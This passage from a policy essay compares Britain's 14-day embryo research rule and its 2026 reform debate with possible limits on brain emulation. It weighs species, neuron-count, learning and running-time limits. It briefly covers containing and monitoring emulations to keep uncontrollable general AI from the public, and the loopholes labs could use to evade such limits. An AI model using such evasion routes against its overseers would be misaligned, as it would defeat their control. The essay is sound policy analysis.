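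The charge is partly unfair. The rule stopped both teams in 2016, and no one seems to have broken it since. Parliament also never promised to keep the limit for ever. It required a new Act for any change, so that scientists would have to argue their case in public and win a vote. Limits of this sort can also become stricter, as when the 1990 Act cut the usual time limit for abortion from 28 weeks to 24.

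But the critics are right to ask what has changed. If the only change is that scientists can now reach the limit, the same argument will support moving the next limit once they reach it. Supporters need a reason for a 28-day limit that would not equally support a 35-day one. The availability of tissue from later stages comes closest to such a reason, although scientists may one day find that tissue inadequate.

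Parliament could guard against this by recording why it chose the new number and what evidence would justify reopening it. The 1990 Act records neither, so people still argue about whether the 14-day limit is based on individuality, pain or simple compromise. Later MPs could test a new request against the written reason, though it would not bind them.

### What the regulators and legislatures have done

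| Body | Date | Position | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISSCR | 2021 | Dropped its ban on going past 14 days and set no new number | None |
| Health Council of the Netherlands | October 2023 | Advised 28 days | None so far |
| HFEA | Late 2024 | Recommended 28 days | None without a new Act |
| Dutch parliament | November 2026 | Kept 14 days but allowed scientists to create embryos | Changes Dutch law |
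| France | 2026 | Reviewing its bioethics law | None yet |

HFEA members discussed the limit in November 2024, and Thompson announced their recommendation to extend it soon after, at the annual conference of the Progress Educational Trust (PET). In a statement published by the HFEA, he said that it was "increasingly possible" to keep embryos alive beyond 14 days, that the research could provide valuable information, and that a longer limit would help Britain remain a country where science can flourish. Under the proposal, the embryo would keep its special status, and scientists would work only for the purposes already in the Act.

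The recommendation carries weight because the HFEA knows this research well and most of its members come from outside the field. But the argument for it has weak points. Nobody had grown a human embryo past 14 days when Thompson spoke, and one of the HFEA's own scientific advisers had just suggested waiting. National competitiveness has no bearing on how people ought to treat a 20-day embryo, though it may interest ministers.

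In the Netherlands, the 2023 advice followed a series of official evaluations of the 2002 Embryo Act. The Act stayed unchanged after those in 2006 and 2012. In 2021, the evaluators questioned the ban on growing embryos past 14 days, and the health minister then asked the Health Council to reconsider it, according to BioNews.

The law that the Dutch Senate passed on 10 November 2026 had a different origin and purpose. Two members of parliament, Jan Paternotte and Hilde Wendel, wanted to let scientists create embryos for research, which Britain has allowed since 1990. Scientists can't use surplus IVF embryos to study the first hours after fertilisation because the embryos are already too old, according to Infobae. The lower house had approved the bill by 90 votes to 59 in December 2025.

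A longer limit would not have helped scientists study those first hours, so the vote was not a judgement on a 28-day limit. But a more ambitious bill could have lost very little support and still passed. The Senate majority was three, so two senators changing sides would have defeated the bill. Infostart's *A holland parlament jóváhagyta az emberi embriók kutatási célú létrehozását* (2026) reports that two small Christian parties opposed it in both houses and the Christian Democrats split. Every senator from the radical-right Party for Freedom voted against it. Aleteia's *Les Pays-Bas autorisent la création d’embryons humains pour la recherche* (2026) reports that one of them, Ilse Bezaan, said good alternatives existed and warned that one relaxation would lead to others.

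The new Dutch law also requires a central committee to decide whether each project is "justified and proportionate", so reviewers must weigh the value of an experiment against the ethical objections to it. The HFEA has no such duty. Parliament could consider adding one for experiments past day 14 if it wanted to extend the limit but make approval stricter.

France revises its bioethics law every few years. In October, Willows (2026) considered in *Embryo research and stem cells in France* what the next revision might mean for embryos, embryo models and stem cells. Legislators had not yet settled any of these questions. If they left the limits at 14 days for embryos and the 28-day stage for the more complete models, French scientists could study models of the fourth week with no living embryo to compare them with.

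### Asking the public

Several groups have tried to find out what people outside science think. The best-known British exercise before 2026 came from the Human Developmental Biology Initiative (HDBI), a research programme funded by the medical charity Wellcome. According to HDBI's *Public dialogue on early human embryo research*, it ran workshops in the summer of 2023, funded by Wellcome and Sciencewise, a public programme that pays for such discussions.

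Participants each spent 15 hours in activities where they met scientists, ethicists, policymakers and people with experience of IVF, such as embryo donors. Most came to support some extension or change to the 14-day rule if regulation was strong and scientists respected the embryo, according to BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension*. They also strongly favoured regulating embryo models. PET's *Public open to doubling of 14-day limit on embryo research* listed their reasons for changing the rule, including better IVF success rates, fewer repeated miscarriages and a better understanding of serious diseases.

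These results show that people can come to accept a longer limit after learning about the research, but not that most of the public accepts one now. The organisers worked for a programme that studies human development, and participants spent much of their time with people who believed in the research. Participants' support also rested partly on medical benefits that nobody can yet promise. The HDBI (2023) described the findings as an initial snapshot to inform later consultation.

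The Nuffield Council on Bioethics began a larger exercise as part of the review of the 14-day rule that it opened in early 2025. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule* describes a dialogue in two stages, run by the polling company Ipsos with two partners:

| | Community conversations | Citizens' Summit |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 200 | 100–110 |
| Recruitment | Through health and social care charities | From a random panel of 25,000 people |
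| Purpose | To hear from groups that health research often misses, and from people with relevant experience | To learn, discuss the options and draw conclusions |
| Format | Workshops, interviews and drop-in sessions | A series of online and in-person meetings |
| Payment | Up to £70 | £540 |

The conversations began in November 2025. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced the summit the following February in *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026). Paying participants and helping with travel and childcare made it easier for people with no particular interest in embryos to take part. Participants considered three approaches to the limit, which the organisers illustrated with nine invented conversations. In one, a father and daughter disagree about embryo research and their Christian faith. In another, a woman talks to her aunt, a doctor, about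 new research into repeated miscarriage.

The organisers did not hold a vote. A vote among 100 people would have been a poor measure of national opinion, since chance alone could shift the result by about ten percentage points either way. A summit is useful for learning what reasons people give after hearing the arguments and whether they change their minds.

An independent group oversaw the dialogue to keep the materials accurate and balanced. Its chair, Nick Hopwood, is a historian of science, and its members included a consultant on faith, specialists in public engagement, and doctors. Marta Shahbazi, a joint lead author of the 2016 Cambridge study, and Rosamund Scott, a law professor and HFEA member, also belonged to the group. Shahbazi and Scott had useful knowledge, but embryologists stand to gain from a longer limit, and the HFEA had already recommended one.

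The early findings are limited. In April 2026 Ipsos told the oversight group that participants in both stages had expressed very similar values, but the minutes do not record what those values implied for the limit (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5*, 2026). Members wanted the report to explain what, if anything, had changed participants' minds, and to include the views of people who would lower the limit or abolish it.

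The Council planned to publish the dialogue's findings and its own final report together. It first expected to finish in mid-2026 and later promised autumn. Neither report seems to have appeared by early December, when the Council updated its web page on the dialogue. The final report may not settle the question, because the Council has said it aims to set out the options and their implications for the government without arguing for a particular outcome. Its background papers of November 2025 also drew no conclusions about policy.

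### Law reform in 2026

Since 2023 the HFEA has asked for a new Act that would cover the time limit on embryo research, give the HFEA stronger powers over clinics, simplify the consent rules and allow a more flexible way of dealing with new science. The King's Speech of May 2026, in which the government listed its bills for the session, included none of this. Julia Chain, who chairs the HFEA, told its members that the omission was disappointing, though she described a recent meeting with senior health officials about law reform as positive.

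Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, then secured a House of Lords debate on 4 June. Her motion concerned "the adequacy of the law on the regulation of fertility treatment", according to the official record republished by Parallel Parliament (2026), and most of the debate was about patients. Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation* describes speeches on unproven extra treatments that clinics sell to IVF patients, surrogacy, and an online fertility company whose collapse the HFEA had no power to deal with.

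The HFEA proposed that patients who donate embryos should no longer have to consent to each named project. Some donors would object to losing that choice, but a simpler rule could increase the supply of embryos, and without more embryos a 28-day limit would make little practical difference. If Parliament extended the limit, it would also need to decide what to do about embryos that patients had already donated. Those patients agreed to experiments that the law required to end by day 14, and a laboratory that wanted to grow their embryos to 28 days ought to ask them again.

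The other contribution came from Lord Winston, the fertility doctor whose embryo tests featured in the debates of 1990. He told peers that HFEA inspectors had given his laboratory a "fantastic review" one year and a "terrible review" the next, and that only the examiners had changed. His closest colleague was so discouraged that he gave up embryo research. This is one scientist's account of his own inspections, but it suggests a risk in letting the regulator approve longer experiments case by case, because decisions that rely more on judgement depend more on who makes them.

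Baroness Blake of Leeds, replying for the government, said that ministers had too little parliamentary time to reform the Act in the current session but were considering possible changes for when time allowed. Deech was disappointed, and called for a select committee to examine the HFEA's proposals and for a draft bill that Parliament could study in advance, according to PET's *House of Lords debate on fertility treatment regulation*. Westminster Brief's *IVF Treatment* records that on 1 July a minister told the Lords that the government was considering a range of reforms. Her example was the regulation of unproven IVF treatments.

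Ministers have political reasons to be cautious, as well as a crowded timetable. A bill to amend the Act would let MPs propose changes on subjects the government would rather avoid. When Parliament last amended the Act, in 2008, opponents of abortion used the bill to force votes on lowering the abortion limit. Opponents of embryo research could try to shorten the 14-day limit or ban the research.

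The Nuffield Council wants changes for embryo models whatever happens to the 14-day rule. It has asked Parliament to state that models are legally distinct from embryos, ban placing one in a uterus, and let regulators test new rules on a small scale. It fears that a British court might otherwise decide that models are embryos, an interpretation that it says has effectively halted the research in Australia. A bill on models might be easier to pass than one on the 14-day limit, since many scientists also want the ban on implantation. But it would change the same Act and invite the same amendments.

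A parliamentary session usually lasts about a year, so the government is unlikely to introduce a bill before the middle of 2027. That bill could deal with patient safety without changing the rules on embryo research.

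## Choosing a limit for brain emulation research

Britain is debating whether to change its limit on embryo research, but it has no limit on brain emulation. A British team emulating a mouse's brain, or one day a person's, would have to follow the usual laws on animals and human tissue when it obtained the brain, but it would not need a licence to run the model. If Parliament wanted to regulate emulation, it could appoint a committee to recommend rules, as Mary Warnock's committee did for embryo research. The committee would need a stopping point that people with different moral views could accept and an inspector could check.

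### The emulated being and the public

The 14-day rule protects embryos, but a limit on emulation might need to protect both the emulated being, which might be able to suffer, and the public, because emulation work could help someone build general AI before anybody knows how to control it.

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine both dangers arising during an AI pause. After AI systems cause disasters in the 2030s, governments ban any system more advanced than the leading model of 2030. The ban does not cover brain emulation, so that work continues, and by 2080 a company has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys. It then builds a human emulation, Emma, by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mind is incoherent at first, then dreamlike, and finally much like an ordinary adult's. The company deceives her, erases her memories, puts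 her through simulated bereavements and adjusts her brain until she reliably does what it wants, then sells copies of her. The ban does not apply to Emma because its drafters had a different technology in mind, much as the 1990 Act's first definition of an embryo did not mention cloning.

The two philosophers list ten ways in which the company wrongs Emma, and several of them are safety measures. Locking her in a secure laboratory, watching her constantly and limiting her abilities all protect the public, but each would seriously wrong an innocent human. Strict controls meant to protect the public could therefore make an emulation's life worse.

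Stopping an embryo experiment on day 13 destroys an embryo that has never been able to feel or think. But an emulated adult has an adult's brain from the start of the run, so deleting it might be the worst thing the laboratory does to it. Bradley and Saad include wrongful destruction in their list for this reason.

An emulation would also be unusually dependent on its makers. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist and an early writer on the ethics of emulation, warned that anybody with access to the computer could erase or change an emulated mind, or copy it without leaving a trace. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, takes up this warning with a thought experiment. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child for a man named Balthasar, but will implant a device that lets him alter the child's personality or kill the child at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks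 it is permissible for Balthasar to accept if everyone in his world always acts justly, but not if everyone is cruel. On this argument, whether it is ethical to make an emulation depends heavily on what stops people from abusing it. A limit on what researchers may build would therefore need to come with rules on how they treat the emulations they make.

Copying also matters to the public, because a thief could send an emulation across the world electronically, which nobody can do with an embryo. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favoured developing emulation software openly. They thought openness would make the technology safer if people could secure the computers that run emulations, but might make it more dangerous if they could not.

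The two purposes come apart when applied to particular projects:

| Project | Could the emulated being suffer? | Could the work help to build general AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A worm's whole nervous system | Doubtful | Hardly |
| A mouse's whole brain in a virtual body | Yes, if any emulation can | Perhaps a little |
| A patch of human cortex that learns | Doubtful | Yes, more than the others |
| A whole human brain that cannot learn, run for one minute | Yes, if any emulation can | Little by itself |

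A ban on emulating whole brains would protect the mouse and the person but would not affect the learning patch of cortex, the sort of partial result that some critics of emulation fear most. A rule strict enough to stop work on the cortex would probably also stop much ordinary neuroscience, and still might not protect the mouse.

### What Sandberg, Birch and Metzinger propose

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg suggested in a talk that it might be best to "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental processes" as the original, and he therefore wanted researchers to give virtual mice virtual painkillers. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of a later talk, suggests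 that an experiment too painful to do on an animal may also be too painful to do on its emulation.

The principle is easy to apply where the law already covers the original animal. A laboratory could do to an emulated mouse only what it may do to a real one. The principle also deals sensibly with parts of brains, because the law does not treat a slice of mouse brain in a dish as a mouse. Some scientists assume that simulations have no such limits. Bradley and Saad mention a 2024 simulation of the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease, whose creators remarked that virtual interventions have no limitations, unlike interventions on people.

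Sandberg's principle does not set a final limit for animals, since British law allows painful experiments on mice under licence. For humans it would come close to a ban. No ethics committee would approve an experiment on a healthy volunteer that ended in the volunteer's death, so by analogy a laboratory could start a human emulation only if it were prepared to keep it going or store it safely. Sandberg himself asked whether people should ever switch off an emulation or should store it indefinitely.

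Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, offers a more specific test, which he devised for brain organoids, small clusters of brain tissue grown from human stem cells. Experts agree that a brain-dead person is not sentient, and present organoids lack a working brainstem, the part at the base of the brain. Under Birch's "brainstem rule", researchers should treat an organoid as a candidate for sentience once it grows or connects to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. He hopes that scientists who disagree about how the brain produces feeling can still accept this rule as a precaution.

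Birch and Browning (2020) suggest that Britain could then bring such organoids under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, which already regulates experiments on sentient animals. Birch's book *The edge of sentience* extends the precautionary approach to people with severe brain injuries, fetuses, insects and AI. The book aims to help people decide what to do when nobody can be sure which of them can feel.

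The brainstem rule fits some emulations well. A model of a mouse's whole brain would meet it if the simulated brainstem worked, and a model of the cortex alone would not. But insects have no brainstem like ours, so the rule can't settle the case of the fruit fly, the most advanced emulation so far. Developers could also evade it. Emma's makers find sleep unproductive and keep returning her to an earlier, wakeful state, so she might never complete a cycle of sleep and waking, though her brain could.

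The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a much broader prohibition. In *Artificial suffering* (2021), he calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" creating consciousness in artificial systems, with finer rules gradually replacing the ban as evidence improves. In an earlier argument that Gizmodo quotes, he compared the first conscious machines to infants deliberately engineered to have mental deficits so that scientists could study them. He argued that the machines would experience their own defects and that nobody would represent them on an ethics committee.

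This comparison is more troubling for emulation than for most kinds of AI. The first human emulations would almost certainly contain wiring mistakes, and Emma spends the equivalent of millions of years confused while engineers correct hers. But the words "knowingly risks" would make Metzinger's ban hard to enforce, because a scientist who sincerely believed that computers can't be conscious wouldn't be knowingly taking the risk. The most optimistic forecasts put a human emulation in the late 2040s, so the ban might also expire just when it was most needed, unless the finer rules were ready.

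*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's call for a moratorium rests on a category error and is unsound in its present form. If so, a ban would block useful research to protect beings that cannot exist. Metzinger would presumably reply that nobody has shown such beings are impossible, and that a mistaken ban would do less harm than mass suffering.

More recent proposals remain general. Bradley and Saad would like a worldwide moratorium on deep learning and emulation systems more advanced than the present leading models, until someone has an adequate plan for both controlling and caring for them. They admit that this may be unrealistic, and suggest as an alternative banning particular designs that show the main signs of consciousness, have dangerous abilities, or both. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation, sets out principles on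 moral status, safety and oversight in its *Ethics Framework*, and holds that people must answer the moral questions before the technology matures. *Digitising Consciousness and Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026), a commentary from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, raised concerns about identity, privacy and governance after Eon Systems announced its emulated fly. Apart from Metzinger's date, none of these proposals contains a number that an inspector could check.

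### Scoring the candidate limits

The 14-day limit was usable because people could count the days, inspectors could check it, it had some moral basis, and Parliament adopted it long before laboratories came close to reaching it. The table compares seven possible limits on emulation against the same standards. The scores are judgements by analogy with embryo research, and others might reasonably mark some differently.

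| Limit | Countable | Observable | Tied to a moral reason | Ahead of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Yes, as a list | Yes | Partly | Yes, for mice and humans |
| Number of neurons | Yes | Yes | Weakly | No |
| Whole brain or part | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Yes, for mice and humans |
| Fidelity | No | Poorly | Yes, but nobody knows what level matters | Unclear |
| Running time | Yes | Yes, from logs | Partly | Yes, for mice and humans |
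| Connection to a body | Mostly | Yes | Unclear | Not for flies |
| Learning during a run | Yes | Yes | Mainly for the public | Mostly |

A limit by species is the easiest to check, because the records of a scan show which species the brain came from. It could also follow existing law, since ASPA protects vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, but not worms or flies. Parliament could therefore ban running emulations of whole vertebrate brains. However, species is only a rough guide to the capacity to suffer. A zebrafish larva is a vertebrate, but it has about 100,000 neurons, fewer than a fruit fly. A laboratory could also combine circuits from mice and humans, and the law would then need a category like the human admixed embryo.

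The number of neurons looks more scientific, and the gaps between the usual laboratory animals are so large that a ceiling could fall well clear of all of them:

| Animal | Neurons | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | – |
| Fruit fly | About 139,000 | 460 times as many |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 500 times as many |
| Human | 86 billion | 1,200 times as many |

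A ceiling of ten million neurons would allow emulations of the worm and the fly but not the mouse. It would also forbid models that hardly anyone worries about, such as the model of 86 billion simplified neurons whose wiring wasn't copied from any brain. Bradley and Saad mention another, a supercomputer model of the human cerebellum with about 68 billion neurons. The cerebellum helps to coordinate movement and contains most of a person's neurons, but people born without one are conscious.

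At the other extreme is CyberChild, a simulated infant that the biophysicist Rodney Cotterill designed in the early 2000s. It had only 21 neurons in each brain region, but Sandberg found it more worrying than much larger models because its regions formed a complex network that was more like an organism. A regulator could therefore learn a model's size from its neuron count, but not much about what might be happening inside it.

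Whether a model includes a whole brain or only part of one is closer to what matters morally, especially if the test follows Birch and focuses on the brainstem. But a laboratory could leave out a minor region and claim that its model was incomplete. Parliament could prevent this with a deeming provision, like the one for the primitive streak, that treats any model connecting a working brainstem to a cortex as a whole brain.

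Fidelity, the amount of biological detail in a model, is the hardest limit to use, because nobody knows how much detail a mind needs. Chomanski summarises an argument by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness may depend on how neurons convert signals between electrical and chemical form. If so, modellers would have to copy processes inside each cell for consciousness to be possible, and today's models would be far below the threshold. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* instead distinguishes simulations, which share only a mathematical structure with a brain, from duplicates, which share its physical properties and causes. An inspector would have to judge each of the paper's six criteria for a duplicate.

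A limit on fidelity might even harm the beings it was meant to protect. Scientists who wanted to stay below it would build cruder emulations, and crude human emulations are the most likely to be confused or in distress.

Connecting an emulation to a body is easy to observe, and it has already been done for flies, if Eon's account of its simulated fly is accurate. But banning bodies might be cruel. A brain takes in the world through the senses, and according to Gizmodo's article, an emulated one would not work properly without a body and surroundings. For an emulated person, having neither might resemble being paralysed in a dark room. An emulation with access to real machines and the internet would be a greater danger to the public than one with a virtual body, so it would make more sense to ban that access.

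Learning is a good candidate for the limit. Most present models have fixed connections, so the limit would be in place before most research reached it. An inspector could check compliance by comparing the strengths of all the connections before and after a run, since any difference would show that the model had learned. A model that can't learn also has limited use as a worker or as a step towards general AI. The rule would have some loopholes, because a network can hold information temporarily in its activity and a user could give it written notes.

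A ban on learning would have mixed effects on the emulated being. An animal that cannot form memories can still feel pain, and a human emulation might be distressed that it could not remember the previous minute. The ban would also stop scientists from using emulations to study memory, which is one of the best reasons for making them.

### Fourteen days on a fast computer

A limit on running time seems the closest match to the 14-day rule, but a computer can run an emulation faster or slower than a biological brain. The law would have to choose between time in the laboratory and time as the emulation would experience it (subjective time). At 100 times the speed of a biological brain, 14 subjective days would pass in about 3.4 hours.

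| Speed compared with life | Real time needed for 14 subjective days | Subjective time in 14 real days |
|---|---|---|
| 1/600 (the cerebellum model) | 23 years | 34 minutes |
| 1/120 (the 86-billion-neuron simulation) | 4.6 years | 2.8 hours |
| 1 | 14 days | 14 days |
| 100 | 3.4 hours | 3.8 years |
| 5 million | A quarter of a second | About 190,000 years |

The last row roughly matches Emma's story, in which one stage of her training takes about ten million subjective years and just under two real ones. The company might reach that pace through speed, parallel copies or both. A limit in real days would allow an emulation almost no subjective time on today's slow simulators and several lifetimes on a fast machine. Subjective time makes more sense for protecting the emulation, because any suffering would happen in subjective time.

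Subjective time can also be measured. A simulation advances in small steps, often a tenth of a millisecond each. At that length, 14 days takes about 12.1 billion steps. The computer could count the steps, and an inspector could multiply the total by the step length to find how much subjective time had passed.

But a laboratory could cheat by changing the units. If it halved the stated length of every step and every other duration in the model, such as how long a neuron takes to recover after firing, the computer would perform the same calculations and the emulation would have the same experiences, but the log would show half the time. The law would need to set the units to match the living animal, for example by requiring the stated recovery time of neurons in a mouse emulation to equal the typical recovery time in a living mouse.

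A time limit on running emulations would have a weaker moral basis than the embryo rule. An embryo starts with no nervous system, so stopping its development early prevents it from ever being able to feel. An emulated adult mouse might feel pain in the first second. A time limit would reduce how much an emulation could suffer but would not prevent suffering, and the fourteenth day would have no particular significance. A much shorter limit might spare an emulation some distress by stopping it before its behaviour broke down. The forum memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimated that a human emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

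A limit on subjective time alone would not be enough to protect the public. A thousand copies of a clever emulation, each working for 13 subjective days, would do about 36 years of work without any copy reaching a 14-day limit. The draft treaty's cap of 16 advanced chips outside monitored facilities would protect the public better. If a human emulation needs 10,000 chips to run at normal speed, 16 chips could run it at no more than 1/625 of that speed, even if they had enough memory to hold it. Fourteen subjective days would then take about 24 years.

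### Whether paused time should count

The 1990 Act does not count the time an embryo spends frozen towards the 14-day limit, because a frozen embryo does not develop. The same reasoning applies to a paused emulation. During a pause, the computer stores the state of every neuron but calculates nothing, so the emulation has no experiences and would not notice the gap. Counting the pause would only penalise a laboratory whose computer broke down.

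But pausing an emulation differs from freezing an embryo in two ways. Many embryos die during thawing, whereas a saved file will restart perfectly any number of times, and the file is also easy to copy. A laboratory could run an emulation for 13 subjective days, save it, make a thousand copies and run each for one more day. Each copy would remember the first 13 days and none would go past day 14, but together they would have run for 1,013 days. A laboratory could also return an emulation to its first day and start again, as Emma's makers often do.

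The simplest rule would count only running time and add together all runs of the same scan. A 14-day allowance would then let a laboratory run one copy for 14 days or 100 copies for 3.4 hours each. This would limit the total experience a scan could produce and remove the advantage of copying and resetting. A team that needed more time would have to obtain another brain, just as an embryologist needs another embryo. For humans, each new brain would require a new donor's consent.

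Storage would still need its own limit, as it does for embryos. A paused emulation can't suffer, but someone could steal it for as long as the file exists. A long pause may also harm an emulated person. Even if 30 years felt like an instant, they could wake to find their family dead. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has asked whether human emulations should have a right to run in real time, so that they can take part in ordinary life. The 1990 Act gives no guidance on this, because an embryo has no relationships to lose.

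### Separate limits for separate dangers

Since no single line protects both the emulation and the public, a committee could reasonably recommend two.

If the limit is meant to protect the emulation itself, the closest equivalent to the 14-day rule is a ban on running a model of a whole human brain. Everyone can understand this ban, and an inspector can tell where a scan came from. There is also a strong moral reason for it, because an accurate human emulation would be the kind most likely to have a person's interests. Even optimists expect that nobody could break the ban for decades. It would allow emulations of worms, flies and mice, as well as all brain scanning and mapping. Sandberg's analogy could govern the animal emulations, giving emulated mice about the same protection as real ones.

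Bradley and Saad's argument might support a stricter limit. They consider it unreasonable to put the chance that Emma has interests like an ordinary human's below 1 per cent, and they argue that even a 1 per cent chance means the company must justify what it does to her. Someone who gave a mouse emulation a similar chance of feeling pain could argue for a ban on emulating vertebrates. But that ban would block the field's next goal. It would also give emulated mice more protection than living ones, because researchers could legally hurt a real mouse but not run a model that might replace it.

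To protect the public, the limit would have to apply much earlier, to learning and computing power. The law might ban running a learning model of mammalian cortex on more than a set number of chips. This would cover large systems that could compete with ordinary AI without affecting most laboratory work. It would not stop a scientist from discovering how neurons learn and publishing the answer, which an AI developer could then use. No limit on emulations could prevent that without forbidding much of the research on memory and dementia. The 2026 memo also expresses doubt that emulations would make a competitive starting point for superintelligence. If it is right, published discoveries endanger the public more than emulations themselves do, and a limit on running models would give only modest protection.

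Both limits would frustrate supporters of an AI pause who hope that emulated people will solve the problem of controlling AI. The ban on whole human brains would forbid their goal, but they could still scan, map and emulate animals for years, and argue for a change when human emulation became possible. Scientists who want a 28-day limit on embryo research also have to work within the current limit while they argue for a change, and the slow progress of law reform shows how long that can take.

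### Minds without a primitive streak

One objection to any of these lines is that minds come in degrees. A fly probably has less of a mind than a mouse, and a mouse less than a person. Modellers have no visible event, comparable to the appearance of the primitive streak in an embryo, that separates creatures with minds from those without.

The Warnock Committee also had to set a sharp limit on a gradual process, and the primitive streak helped mainly by giving it a reason to choose a limit near 14 days. A ban on emulating whole human brains has a similar reason for its limit, and a whole brain is easier to recognise than the streak.

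The embryo limit, however, had a safety margin that emulation lacks. Scientists could say that a 14-day embryo has nothing to feel pain with, but nobody can say that of an emulated fly or mouse. Expert opinion doesn't provide a safety margin either. Bradley and Saad cite a 2020 survey in which half of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, and 22 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. In a separate survey of consciousness scientists, 67 per cent thought that machines could be conscious and 12 per cent did not.

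Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, recommend that people avoid designing AI systems whose moral status is unclear. This is good advice for an engineer who can choose between building a simple tool and something more like a person. But brain emulation researchers can't get from the worm to the human without emulating the animals in between, and the moral status of those emulations is unclear. Following the advice strictly would end the research at about the fly, or perhaps earlier.

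Birch looks for precautions that people with different theories of consciousness can agree on. Farhan Lakhany argues that this can't be done without taking sides. Birch treats the view that every living thing is conscious as reasonable, but his working tests leave out plants and single-celled organisms. Lakhany thinks Birch must either include all living things, which would guide nobody, or rely on scientific evidence about particular creatures, which means favouring some theories over others. This is a serious criticism of a framework that claims to be neutral, but it matters less to a legislature, which can take sides openly. Parliament rejected the view that an embryo has a child's status from fertilisation, and its 14-day limit has lasted even though not everyone agrees with it.

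Another response is to let protection rise by degrees to match the facts. Bradley and Saad suggest a tax on AI systems that would increase with the number of signs of moral status a system shows and with how badly its owner treats it. A developer could still build a system whose moral status is doubtful, but would pay more tax for mistreating it. The tax would avoid an arbitrary threshold, but inspectors would have to score every system's signs of moral status and its treatment, which would create the disputes among experts that Warnock wanted to keep out of court. The tax would also let a rich company pay to do what a ban would forbid.

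A marker would be easier to detect in an emulation than in an embryo. Checking for a primitive streak usually kills the embryo, but a computer can record every simulated neuron without disturbing the run, so an inspector could look in the logs for a brainstem signal or a sleep-wake cycle. At 100 times real speed, a full day's cycle would take about 14 minutes. If scientists ever agree on which patterns of activity indicate feeling, they could test old recordings for them, and a legislature could then replace a limit on species with one based on activity.

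## Running a licensing body for emulation research

If Parliament banned running emulations of whole human brains, or capped how long a laboratory may run an emulated mouse, somebody would have to license laboratories and check that they complied. Nobody appears to have published a design for such a body, so anyone planning one has to reason by analogy from the HFEA. However, several people have suggested copying Britain's embryo regime for AI in general.

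### Proposals to copy the embryo regime for AI

Verity Harding, who used to lead policy at the AI company DeepMind, makes the best-known case in her book *AI Needs You*, which draws lessons from the space race, embryo research and the internet. She told TIME that AI is "too important just to be left to the AI community alone". According to a review in the Morning Star, she points out that the Warnock Committee produced rules people could agree on during the culture wars of the 1980s. The reviewer was less sure about another of her examples, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, because only two fairly stable powers could reach space at the time.

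Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative peer, made a similar argument in the House of Lords in January 2026. She said the government's AI Security Institute tests what AI models do, but nobody has the job of deciding what they should do (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). She wanted philosophers, ethicists and social scientists to work that out, as Warnock's committee had for embryo research. When she asked again later that month, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that the institute already studied AI's effects on society and that existing regulators were acting, but did not offer a commission (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026).

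The embryo research precedent fits brain emulation better than it fits the AI that both Hardings had in mind. Warnock's committee and Parliament took eight years to set a limit, and no laboratory reached it in that time. General AI systems already have a mass market and change every few months. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, so a committee on emulation could take as long and still set a limit before any laboratory reached it.

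Other campaigners want licences but do not rely on Warnock. ControlAI, a British campaign group, proposes turning national AI safety institutes into independent regulators that would license the companies building the most powerful models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, argues that such regulators need proper resources and a basis in statute. Emulation research still consists of separate experiments, so licensing each project, as the HFEA does, would suit it better for now than licensing companies.

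### What should need a licence

The HFEA's control begins with a live human embryo. An emulation has no equally obvious starting point, and a regulator could begin its control when a team scans a brain, reconstructs its wiring or runs the model.

A licence to scan would be the easiest to enforce. Scanning a whole mammalian brain takes costly microscopes and years of work, so few laboratories could do it in secret. But the licence would mostly cover ordinary neuroscience, and the law on animal experiments already protects the animal that supplies the brain. A licence to reconstruct a brain from scans would be much harder to run. Hundreds of researchers and volunteers corrected the 2024 map of the fly's brain, as Троицкий вариант describes, and a regulator could hardly license each of them.

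The map of the male fruit fly's brain, released in September 2026, came with a licence that lets anyone reuse it, according to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*. Within days the software engineer Alex Wormuth had connected a simulation of the fly's neurons to the video game Doom, Leong (2026) reports in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*. Each frame of the game stimulated the simulated visual neurons, and the program turned the resulting activity into moves. According to La Nación's *Crearon la versión digital del cerebro de una mosca*, Wormuth also fed the network price charts so that it could trade cryptocurrency, and other enthusiasts used it to sort email, which it did with about 80 per cent of the accuracy of a small conventional neural network.

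These were stunts more than emulations. The developers chose which cells would press which buttons, so the fly's own control of movement played little part. Moise (2026) reports in *Creierul unei musculițe a fost cartografiat* that Wormuth included connections that could change with experience, but that his documentation says the model has not yet shown any learning. Even so, within a week a hobbyist had tried to add learning, the feature that supporters of a pause on AI might most want to restrict. A regulator that licensed every running model of a brain would spend its time on game projects like these.

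A workable scheme could require a licence to run any model of a whole vertebrate brain and exempt models of insect and worm brains. It could also require laboratories to register a whole-brain map of a mammal before releasing it, because nobody can withdraw a map once it is published. Registration would make it harder for scientists to check each other's reconstructions, which they do by sharing them.

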